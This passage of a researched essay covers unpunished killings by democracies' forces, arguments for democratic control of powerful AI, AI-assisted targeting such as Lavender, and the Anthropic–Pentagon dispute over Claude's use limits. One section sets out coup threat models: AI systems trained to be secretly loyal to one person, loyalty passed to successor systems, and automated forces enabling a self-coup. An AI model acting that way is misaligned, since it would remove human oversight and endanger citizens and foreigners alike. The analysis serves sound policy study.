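| Australian special forces, mainly 2009–13 | 4 to 8 years | McBride, ABC, Brereton | two former soldiers charged, some officers lost medals | squadron disbanded, compensation scheme |
| British special forces, 2010–13 (alleged) | 4 to 7 years | press, officers, families | none so far | public inquiry |

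The five cases involve roughly 630 to 1,070 deaths if all the allegations are true, and Calley is the only person a court has convicted of any of them. The men who faced murder charges were mostly junior, and no general or minister went to prison. One innocent reason is that it is easier to prove who fired a gun than what a distant commander knew. But commanders also decide what the police hear, so they can protect themselves as well as their men.

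The oldest killings became known abroad fastest, because foreign observers could visit Rawagede and the law required an inquest at Hola. The special forces in Afghanistan were harder to observe because they worked at night, in remote villages, under strict official secrecy. Early exposure did not guarantee justice, since the widows of Rawagede waited 64 years for a ruling.

Hola is the only case where exposure clearly helped end the practice soon afterwards. The American, Australian and British reforms all came after the killing they addressed had stopped for other reasons, usually because troops had changed tactics or gone home.

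### Those who refused and those who reported

At My Lai several soldiers refused to fire. One of them, Michael Bernhardt, later confirmed Ridenhour's account. Their refusal did not stop the others. But Thompson, who was outside the company's chain of command and had two armed men with him, interrupted the killing.

Christopher Green, a British reservist, was also an outsider. In 2012 he questioned a raid in which special forces killed three brothers in the Afghan village of Rahim. Intelligence officers in his own unit thought the men were farmers. LBC's *Solider called 'Taliban-loving apologist' after reporting concerns over Army raid* reports that a special forces liaison officer called him a "Taliban-loving apologist" and that he was not allowed to see the video of the raid, although he had clearance. The British government gave the brothers' mother £3,634, about £1,200 for each son. *British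 inquiry hears claims of prisoner abuse, unlawful killings* (Bicer, 2026) reports that Green regrets not speaking out sooner.

The chance that somebody will report a massacre depends partly on how many people know about it. Suppose each of them has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With a hundred people, as at My Lai, the chance of at least one report that year is 87 per cent (1 minus 0.98 to the power of 100). With a patrol of five, it is under 10 per cent. Real soldiers do not decide independently, because they share loyalties and fears, so even a large group can keep a secret for years, but killing by small teams is still harder to discover.

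A raid in Afghanistan still involved people besides the men who fired, including the helicopter crews who flew them in, the Afghan partner units who accompanied them, and the staff officers who read their reports. N1466 became suspicious at a desk, by comparing the number of bodies with the number of weapons, as *Newsweek* had done with Speedy Express. In Britain many people noticed, and several senior officers recorded their concerns in 2011, according to the BBC's *SAS had golden pass to get away with murder, inquiry told*, but their chain of command could ignore their reports.

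### Torture without scars

Scrutiny can also change how soldiers commit a crime without stopping it. The political scientist Darius Rejali argues in *Torture and Democracy* (2007) that this happened with torture. Police and soldiers from Britain, France and the United States did much to develop "clean" techniques, such as electric shocks, near-drowning, noise and forced standing, which cause severe pain but leave few lasting marks. Rejali argues that they did so because journalists, courts and human rights groups were watching them, and a prisoner without scars has trouble proving what happened. Many dictatorships adopted the same techniques when international monitoring spread in the later twentieth century.

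Rejali's evidence is a historical pattern, and techniques also spread because interrogators taught them to each other. But his account explains why countries with a free press would favour methods that take more effort than a beating. Monitoring may have reduced the amount of torture as well as changing its form, so his account does not show that monitoring is useless.

Soldiers cannot hide a killing so easily, because it leaves a body, but they can falsify the reason for it. The rules allowed them to shoot fighters, so a false account had to make the dead look like fighters. Brereton found that Australian soldiers carried weapons or radios, which they called "throwdowns", to place beside the dead. A member of an Afghan partner unit told British police that he saw a British soldier put a rifle next to an unarmed person the soldier had killed.

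### Whether the methods come home

Democracies mostly do not commit mass killings of their own voters. An important exception occurred in Paris on 17 October 1961, when police attacked Algerians demonstrating peacefully against a curfew. The police chief, Maurice Papon, had earlier run the repression in eastern Algeria. Officials at first admitted three deaths, while historians' estimates range from dozens to over 200. The victims were legally French, but few French people treated them as fellow citizens. In February 1962 Papon's police caused the deaths of nine French protesters, and hundreds of thousands of people attended the funeral. The contrast supports the view that people in a democracy are safest when other voters see them as fellow citizens.

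Torture has more often spread from abroad to the home country. Jon Burge served as a military policeman in Vietnam and later became a police commander in Chicago. He and his men tortured more than a hundred suspects there between 1972 and 1991, nearly all of them black, and used electric shocks on some. A federal jury convicted him in 2010 of lying about the torture, but the time limit for prosecuting the torture itself had already passed.

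### Disclosure and punishment under autocracies

Autocracies are usually worse at uncovering, punishing and stopping killings by their own forces. In 2022 Russian troops killed hundreds of civilians in the Ukrainian town of Bucha. Russians could not report it, and the world found out within days because Ukraine recaptured the town. Vladimir Putin gave an honorary title to a brigade that Ukraine accused of the killings, and a Russian court sentenced the opposition politician Ilya Yashin to eight and a half years in prison for talking about them online. Australia also jailed McBride, but it let newspapers and broadcasters investigate killings by its own soldiers and charged some of those soldiers.

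Authoritarian governments sometimes punish individual soldiers. In 2003 a Russian court sentenced Colonel Yuri Budanov to ten years in prison for murdering a young Chechen woman, a harsher outcome than any British soldier has faced over the SAS raids. But their leaders usually face punishment only after the regime falls. Argentina's courts convicted members of its military junta in 1985, two years after the country returned to democracy.

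In 1940 the Soviet secret police shot about 22,000 Polish prisoners, many of them in the forest of Katyn. The Soviet government blamed Germany until 1990, when it admitted the truth as Mikhail Gorbachev was opening up the political system. Russian prosecutors closed their investigation in 2004 without charging anyone and kept the reasons secret, and Russian courts rejected the relatives' appeals. The widows of Rawagede waited longer, but they won their case in the courts of the Netherlands, whose soldiers had killed their husbands.

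## The case for placing powerful AI under democratic control

Democracies are usually better than autocracies at exposing and punishing killings by their own forces, which is one reason many people would rather democracies held the most dangerous technologies. The best-known advocate of this view for AI is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He and others argue that AI will soon give somebody enormous power, and that democracies should get it before dictatorships do.

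### What the advocates propose

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its own supply of advanced chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the medical and economic benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that even its worst enemies would eventually give up competing in return for those benefits. He called the result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He wrote much less about abuse by democracies, but acknowledged that they often treat their own citizens unjustly and hoped that AI would make courts more impartial.

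He was more worried by January 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his doubt that our social and political systems possess "the maturity to wield" the power AI will bring. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he ranked democracies that lead in AI second among the actors he feared, behind the Chinese Communist Party but ahead of other undemocratic countries and AI companies. Because AI tools need so few people to operate them, he argued, a government could get around the safeguards that stop its army and spies from turning on its citizens. He called mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home "entirely illegitimate". He also suggested treating certain offensive uses of autonomous weapons, which attack without a further human decision, as crimes against humanity.

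*Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, describes the coalition in more detail. Members would share chips, defend each other, and admit any country that met their standards, which would include rejecting AI-powered repression. Amodei wants to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons because he sees "no justification for their use against Americans", but he accepts them for defence against foreign adversaries. He would require these weapons to respond to court orders and legislation, and perhaps let judges or a legal panel switch them off. Anthropic also says democracies must lead in AI and that they currently have a substantial lead in computing power.

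Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar case in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the American government to take charge of developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his prediction that those who have superintelligence will wield "complete dominance" over those who don't. He proposed that, once it was clear the United States would win, it should offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted limits on the spread of the technology. He feared that the head of a private AI company might become able to overthrow the government, and he trusted the American constitution to restrain the government.

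Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in the *Washington Post* in July 2024 that a democratic vision for AI must prevail over an authoritarian one. His article focused on what authoritarian governments would do with AI. OpenAI's 2018 charter is broader and commits the company to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power".

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to acquire AI as capable as people. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. In October 2024 President Biden's administration had set some limits on how national security agencies could use AI. The rules barred them from using it to suppress free speech unlawfully, or to estimate civilian casualties before an attack unless they had tested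 it rigorously and trained staff supervised it. The rules therefore offered some protection to foreigners as well as Americans.

Written out in steps, the argument that these proposals share is:

1. The most powerful AI will give its holder decisive power over everyone else.
2. Somebody will hold it.
3. Democracies use power with more restraint than autocracies.
4. A democracy that holds this power will remain a democracy.
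5. So democracies should hold it.

### How decisive the advantage would be

People who expect AI to be decisive usually predict that it will take over the research that improves AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) explains their reasoning. Each system helps design a better one, so the leader progresses faster and faster and its rivals fall further behind. The leader then uses its systems to invent weapons and defences, until it can disarm any rival with little loss to itself.

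*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an example of how a small head start could grow. Suppose two economies follow the same accelerating curve, with size e^(t²) at time t, but one started a unit of time earlier. The leader's economy is larger by a factor of e^((t+1)² − t²) = e^(2t+1), which is about 20 when t is 1 and about 150 when t is 2. If both economies grew at the same constant rate, the factor would not change.

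In the example, the follower cannot copy the leader, but the history of the atomic bomb suggests that followers often can. The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1945, but Soviet spies had already obtained information from the Manhattan Project, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. The American monopoly did not get the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe in the years between.

Katzke and Futerman think that AI would be decisive only if it brought a sudden leap in military capability and could defeat an enemy's nuclear deterrent. With gradual progress, other states could keep up, or attack the project before the leader finished it. Many experts expect gradual progress, which would leave less reason to hurry. Foreign civilians might still be in danger, since the United States bombed Vietnam without dominating the world.

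It is also uncertain whether anyone must hold such power. States have sometimes given up terrible weapons. The United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and most countries have joined the 1972 treaty that bans these weapons. But the Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly built a huge programme, so a promise to give up decisive AI would be worth little unless other states could check it.

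### Restraint towards citizens and towards foreigners

There is good evidence that democracies are more restrained toward their own citizens, whom full democracies have rarely massacred since 1900. This would favor giving powerful AI to a democracy if the only concern were how a government would use it on its own population.

But the advocates mainly have foreigners in mind. Amodei imagines a nation's AI as a country of 100 million geniuses, and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence. He writes that the Chinese people "have no voice in the actions of their government", but they would have no voice in the coalition's decisions either.

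The evidence that democracies show restraint towards foreigners is much weaker, since the studies by Rummel, Downes, and Valentino and colleagues did not find that democracies kill fewer of them.

Most of the wars in these studies were between states that could fight back, so they may not show what a democracy would do with overwhelming superiority. If Downes is right that democracies attack civilians out of desperation, a democratic coalition that could not lose might spare them.

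The colonial record suggests the opposite. Settlers in California and Queensland killed people to take their land, though the settlers were in little danger of losing. The analogies people use for a decisive AI advantage resemble these conquests more than the wars in Downes's data. Amodei likens a nation without powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing American marines. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, quoted by Amadori and colleagues, compare a nation that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs.

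Much would therefore depend on what the holder wanted. A coalition that only wanted to be safe from attack would have little reason to kill civilians, while one that wanted to overthrow hostile governments or control their resources would have more reason to. Decisive power would also weaken one of the better-documented restraints, pressure from allies and trading partners, because the holder might no longer depend on them.

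Amodei also wants democracies to use their intelligence services "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". The precedents are poor because the United States supported authoritarian forces in most of its covert attempts at regime change during the Cold War.

The Decoder describes Amodei's plan for a coalition as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". During the Cold War, the United States protected allies such as Yahya Khan while their armies massacred civilians. Amodei's rule that members must reject AI-powered repression is stricter than anything the United States required of its allies then. But a coalition that needed a member's chip factories or bases would be tempted to overlook that member's abuses, as the State Department seems to have done when it applied the Leahy law to Israel.

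Most of the limits that Amodei proposes protect people at home. His requirement that autonomous weapons obey courts could also protect foreigners, but American, Dutch and British judges have recently left decisions about support for Israel's war to their governments. Treating some attacks as crimes against humanity would protect foreigners more. That would still require a court able to try the leaders of a powerful democracy, and the United States has responded to the ICC with sanctions.

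### Whether the holder would stay democratic

Rich democracies have seldom collapsed. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported in 1997 that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Their finding is less reassuring now, because the V-Dem project stopped classifying Hungary as a democracy in 2018, when Hungary was much richer than Argentina had been in 1975.

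V-Dem's 2025 report counted 45 countries that were becoming more autocratic. Of these, 27 were democracies when the decline began, and only 9 were still democracies at the end of 2024. These figures cover only countries already in decline, so they do not mean that two-thirds of all democracies will fail. They suggest that a decline is hard to stop, even when the government causing it lacks powerful AI.

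Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI system powerful enough to defeat foreign armies would also be decisive at home, making a coup far easier for whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services. They add that a race to build such a system would force developers to work quickly, in secret and without public input. Such a project would resemble the secretive agencies that Rummel thought could work as small dictatorships inside a democracy.

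This puts the first and fourth steps of the argument in conflict. The more decisive AI turns out to be, the more it matters that a dictatorship does not get it first, but the harder it becomes for courts, legislators and voters to control the people who have it.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how a small group could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to take part, but a leader could replace them with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could also train a system to be secretly loyal to that person, and the system might pass this loyalty on to later systems it helped to build. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan the coup and break into military computers.

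*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a company might build an automated army from scratch, and warns of a "self-coup", in which people in office use such forces to stay there. A self-coup is probably the hardest case to prevent, because an elected leader already has lawful command of the army and might have the automated forces in place before giving any plainly illegal order.

Some safeguards could reduce the danger. Katzke and Futerman say a superintelligent system would have to follow moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. Amodei's proposal to give judges an off switch has a similar purpose. Both ideas are sensible, but somebody would have to build them in before the system became powerful, and a leader planning a coup would try to remove them. Amodei supports arming democracies with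 AI only "carefully and within limits".

### What defenders can reply

Defenders of democratic control can point out that autocracies have killed far more people than democracies have, foreigners as well as citizens. Rummel's estimates for Nazi Germany, and for Japan between 1937 and 1945, total about 27 million murders, nearly all of foreigners. Democracies killed perhaps a million people by bombing German and Japanese cities in the same war.

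The worst autocracies have been much worse than the worst democracies. The statistical comparisons do not fully show this difference, because they measure how often each type of government kills on a large scale, or whether its type predicts the death toll, and a few exceptionally murderous regimes have little effect on either result. If one government might hold decisive power for decades, the worst government that could hold it matters more than the average one.

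Norms have also improved since 1945. Democracies have given up most of their colonies, and no parliament today could openly fund a force like Queensland's Native Police. But an AI advantage could again give democracies control over people who cannot vote in their elections, and the war in Gaza suggests that these norms are weaker when a government believes its survival is at stake.

Finally, democratic control of AI should be judged against a realistic alternative. Amodei thinks the most likely rival is China, which already uses AI in its repression of the Uyghurs. If China's government gained an unbeatable lead in AI, it could become almost impossible for its own 1.4 billion people to remove. The risk to people elsewhere is harder to judge from history. China has fought no major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, while the United States has fought several, but China has only recently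 acquired the means to fight far from home.

Someone who lives in neither country could reasonably prefer an American lead, because American journalists, courts and voters sometimes expose a killing or end a war. This is a stronger reason to prefer one government over another than to want any government to have decisive power, since exposure has usually come after the killing.

### Alternatives to control by one democracy

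Katzke and Futerman want states to agree not to build superintelligence. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Suppose a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p. Its expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better whenever p is greater than one in nine. This is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could work even if inspectors might miss some violations. Satellites can detect very large data centres, and auditors and whistleblowers could provide further evidence.

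The conclusion depends on how much a state expects to gain by winning alone. If victory is worth 12 instead of 2, a state will race even if it is certain the other will not. Katzke and Futerman think victory is worth little because it risks war, loss of control and the end of democracy, but advocates of a democratic lead hope for an "eternal 1991". Amodei says he is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, though he sees some chance of it on biological weapons. Katzke and Futerman concede that a ban would be harder to check if developers learned to train powerful systems at many small sites.

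Under other proposals, states would build the most powerful AI in a single international project. This would give more of the world's people some say through their governments. But the project would also include unelected governments, and a coup inside it would threaten everyone.

Another approach is to prevent anyone from gaining a decisive lead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and the chip industry across democratic countries, and giving many parties access to the best AI. Countries that still needed each other could then restrain each other. The main objection is that wider access creates more chances for misuse. Amodei fears that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons, and points out that this would only have to happen once. He also notes that a balance between several powers would not stop their governments from using AI against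 their own people.

Slowing down would give governments time to write rules and researchers time to learn how to control the systems. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the twentieth century at ten times its actual speed, so that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought that deciding within 24 hours would have been far riskier. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the race Amodei recommends conflicts with America's own security interests.

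The main objection to slowing down is that a rival might not. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America holds back. If the government cares only about national survival, it will go ahead, even though this puts all of humanity at risk.

However, an agreement that cut the second probability below 10 per cent would reverse the choice, and an open bid for military superiority could raise that probability. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring this "security dilemma", in which a step that one country considers defensive looks like aggression to another. A rival that expected to lose the race might attack the leading country's data centres and chip factories before the system was ready, which could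 start a war between nuclear powers.

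## How AI could weaken the checks on lethal force

Democracies have found out about killings by their own forces largely because those forces employ many people, some of whom refuse orders, talk to reporters or die in the fighting. AI that follows orders could do much of the same work with fewer people. How much protection foreign civilians would lose depends on how well each of these checks protected them before.

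### Soldiers who refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. It describes two ways in which soldiers, police and spies restrain a government. A government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population its forces come from, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Members of the forces can also refuse particular orders, individually or as an organisation. The paper argues that AI weakens both restraints, because a government with automated surveillance and weapons needs fewer people to carry out its orders. It adds that AI systems, if their operators can control them, do not "challenge authority based on personal convictions", which makes them attractive to governments that value control.

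Governments' fear of being overthrown has never done much to protect foreigners. American troops were unlikely to mutiny over attacks on Filipino villages, and Queensland recruited its Native Police far from the districts they patrolled. Losing this restraint would mainly endanger a state's own citizens, for instance by making an AI-enabled coup easier.

If machines replaced soldiers, foreigners would lose the protection of soldiers who refuse to shoot. That protection was never reliable, since the soldiers who refused at My Lai did not stop the others from killing. But Hugh Thompson landed his helicopter there to save villagers, which a machine built only to obey would not have done. Commanders may also decide not to give an order because they expect their soldiers to refuse it. Nobody can measure how often this happens, because orders that are never given leave no record.

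### People who talk

The fewer people know about an unlawful killing, the longer it is likely to stay hidden. If each of them has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a year, the chance that at least one has done so reaches 50 per cent after about four months when a hundred people know, about a year and nine months when twenty know, and almost seven years when five know.

Software could also replace the people who tend to notice suspicious killings, such as the British officer N1466. If a program had written the summaries of the raids, he might never have seen the numbers of bodies and weapons side by side.

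On the other hand, software keeps records, and one person can copy them. A programme with few staff might have fewer leaks, but each might reveal more.

### Casualties that voters notice

Voters notice the deaths of their own soldiers more readily than those of foreign civilians, so weapons that put no soldiers at risk might make it easier to start a war. Walsh and Schulzke (2015), in *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, tested this on more than 3,000 Americans recruited online. Each person read one of twelve invented news stories about a planned American attack in Yemen. The stories varied the means of attack (drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops) and its purpose (fighting terrorists, punishing a state that threatened oil shipments, stopping mass killing, or protecting a government from its internal enemies). The drone stories stated that no American personnel would be at risk.

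Respondents preferred drones to ground troops for all four purposes, and to piloted aircraft for all but stopping mass killing. But the differences were small. Replacing ground troops with drones changed support by about as much as the gap in support between men and women. Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip opinion in an evenly divided country but would not make an unpopular war popular. They also expected autonomous drones to add little further support, because a drone's pilot is already out of danger.

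The real effect may be smaller still, because respondents may assume that a president who sends drones faces a different kind of war from one who sends infantry, and react to that. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore ran three new versions of the experiment in which the weather determined whether the United States used drones or ground troops. Support for the two kinds of attack no longer differed.

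These results are evidence against the fear that voters will support any war fought by machines. They are less informative about long wars, because they measure first reactions to a brief story, and a war in which none of the country's own soldiers die might drop out of the news. Walsh and Schulzke's point about autonomy also applies mainly to air strikes. Occupying a country still takes soldiers who can die, as it did in Vietnam and Iraq. If robots could replace them, voters would no longer see their own soldiers die, which is what has most often turned them against such wars.

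Voters also care about foreign civilians when they are told how many are likely to die. *Too Brutal for War* (Herzog 2026) describes an experiment that varied the expected civilian deaths, the effectiveness and the weapon in hypothetical strikes. The expected deaths had the strongest effect on Americans' support. The experimenters supplied those death estimates, but in a war the government usually supplies them, perhaps using the same software that proposed the strike.

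*Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) notes that existing experiments on autonomous weapons focus almost entirely on Americans and often describe the targets as terrorists, which may inflate approval of the weapons.

### The work of choosing targets

Finding a particular person to attack used to take analysts many hours of reading intercepted messages, watching video and working out where he lived. This limited how many people an air force could hunt one by one, though it never limited area bombing, which did not require identifying anyone.

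As far as the public record shows, Israel has gone furthest in removing that limit. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence unit, complained in a book of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, according to *'Lavender'*, an investigation published by +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call in April 2024. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli armed forces until January 2023, said on the record that a machine had produced 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war with Hamas, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year.

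The investigation relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that a program called Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including low-ranking ones, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war in Gaza. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of their account, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they shared with known militants. The summary also says that intelligence staff knew the program was right only about 90 per cent of the time, and that they spent seconds on each name, mostly confirming that the target was a man. Fortune could not verify any of these claims.

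According to The Conversation, one officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and added only a "rubber stamp". The table shows why an army might accept such brief reviews. I assume 37,000 names and a 2,000-hour working year.

| Time spent on each name | Total work for one person |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5 weeks |
| 10 minutes | 3 years |
| 1 hour | 18 years |
| 1 working day | 148 years |

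If 90 per cent accuracy means that nine in ten of the people Lavender marked were militants, about 3,700 were not. The real number could be higher or lower, depending on how the army defined a militant and checked its sample. The estimate also leaves out the relatives and neighbours who died when the army bombed a marked man at home.

The Israeli military denies the main claims. According to Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it told the *Guardian* that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It also says that analysts must examine each target independently. *Expedient or Reckless?* adds that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

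Both accounts could be partly true. A program can officially be a database while tired officers treat its output as a list of people to kill. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, suggests that reviews might have become so cursory because people tend to trust a machine's answer, commanders wanted many targets, and analysts were worn out. None of this requires malice, so it is likely to happen in other armies too. Only the army's own records could show how long officers spent on each name, and the army has not published them.

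### Legal review

In many armies, lawyers advise commanders on whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. If a lawyer takes half an hour to review each target and a program proposes 100 a day, the army needs 50 hours of legal work every day, or more than six lawyers doing nothing else. It can hire them, shorten the reviews, or let lawyers approve whole categories of target in advance.

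Advance approval is the most worrying choice because it looks like legal review. Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine described sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without thoroughly checking them, much like the blanket permissions some officials gave in South Vietnam.

Delay also has risks, because a commander who waits for a lawyer may lose a target who is about to launch a rocket. That is a good argument for deciding quickly about rocket crews, but not about men asleep at home.

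### What American forces have done with AI

In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of the American command responsible for the Middle East, acknowledged that software had helped identify targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Press reports attribute much of the speed of the American strikes on Iran in 2026 to AI, though outsiders cannot check how much of the target selection it did.

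American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024, and a version for national security work since March 2025, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that Claude also supported American operations in the Iran war. These reports do not establish that Claude helped decide whom to kill, because "supporting" an operation can mean anything from translating messages to proposing targets.

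### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic let the military use Claude for many things it forbade ordinary customers to do, including analyzing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations. It kept two limits, against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and it could not directly see what the military did with the model.

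In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously, and argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance.

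On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were inconsistent, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and by early March the department had designated the company a risk under two separate laws.

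Anthropic sued over both designations, and the courts disagreed.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in March and again in August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that officials had no evidence it would sabotage its model. She noted that just after the department took these measures, it was still negotiating with Anthropic and telling the company that they were "very close".

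In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while the case went on, citing the need to secure AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

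On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, repeated on television that Anthropic was a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out weapons development and battle management, which is much broader than the two limits in the court record.

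A company's ability to refuse an army is a new but weak check on lethal force. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. One company's refusal is therefore a bit like one soldier's, because someone else can do the job. Anthropic's limits also protected Americans more than foreigners. Only the limit on autonomous warfare covered people abroad, and it still let the military use Claude to help a human officer choose whom to bomb.

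The American public mostly sided with the company. In a poll of 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, 53 per cent said AI companies should be allowed to restrict uses such as domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and 29 per cent said they must give the military full access, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington technology think tank. The administration still went ahead two days later.

### Why software might kill fewer civilians

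The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that machines could behave better in war than people do. A robot does not fear for its life, so it can wait to see whether an approaching man is armed, and it does not kill out of revenge. Frightened or angry soldiers who could not tell villagers from fighters did much of the killing in guerrilla wars, and a machine might have spared many of those villagers. RUSI also accepts that combining many sources of intelligence could, in theory, make targeting much more accurate.

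Software could also make it harder to lie about killings. Australian soldiers placed weapons beside people they had killed. Recording video and the time of every shot would make that harder to get away with, and a program could automatically run N1466's comparison of bodies and weapons on every raid.

This case is strong for murders that soldiers commit against orders but weak for killing that governments or commanders chose. The British bomber crews over Hamburg and the officials who cut the ration in the Deccan were carrying out policy, and a machine free of fear and anger would have done so at least as reliably.

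Deaths can also rise even as accuracy improves. Suppose that an air force makes 100 strikes a month and hits the wrong person in 20 of them. It then adopts software that halves the error rate but makes targets so easy to find that it strikes 500 times a month. It now hits the wrong person 50 times a month. The outcome depends on whether commanders use the time the software saves to check more carefully or to attack more often, and in Gaza, if the officers' account is right, they attacked more often.

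Records help only if someone outside the unit can read them and nobody can erase them. For example, a contractor erased the British special forces files.

### Requiring a human decision

Rocco's *New Poll* reports a survey in which 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. American policy on autonomous weapons already calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

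Such a rule can mean little, since an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from Lavender has formally made the decision. A useful rule would specify what the officer must see, set a minimum time for each target, and cap the number that one person may approve in a shift. It would slow the army down by design, so commanders would resist it in wars they feared losing, where it would matter most.

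### Independent audit

Auditors can estimate the error rate of a target list from a random sample. If the rate is about 10 per cent, roughly 865 files would be enough to measure it to within two percentage points, however long the list. At an hour per file, one person could finish in 22 weeks and a team of 22 in one week, so an army with time to draw up a list of 37,000 people would also have time to audit it.

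Auditors would struggle to get access and to find out the truth about the people in the sample. After a strike the evidence is often under the rubble, so they should check the names before any attack. They would have to work outside the chain of command, since British commanders were able to ignore warnings from within it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) proposes something similar for AI companies that use their most powerful systems only internally. Oversight boards would supervise such use, and companies would share safety information with cleared staff and selected government agencies. Armed forces already have cleared inspectors, so the idea could work for them too. But the proposal relies partly on the government to watch the company, and when the government itself does the killing, another branch of the state has to watch it.

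### Letting legislators into secret programmes

The legislature is the obvious body to oversee the use of AI in lethal force. Congress's intelligence committees reviewed drone strikes, but they depended on figures from the executive. With AI, they could ask for the system's logs, test results and error rates, and hire engineers to examine them. The executive would find these records harder to distort than a briefing.

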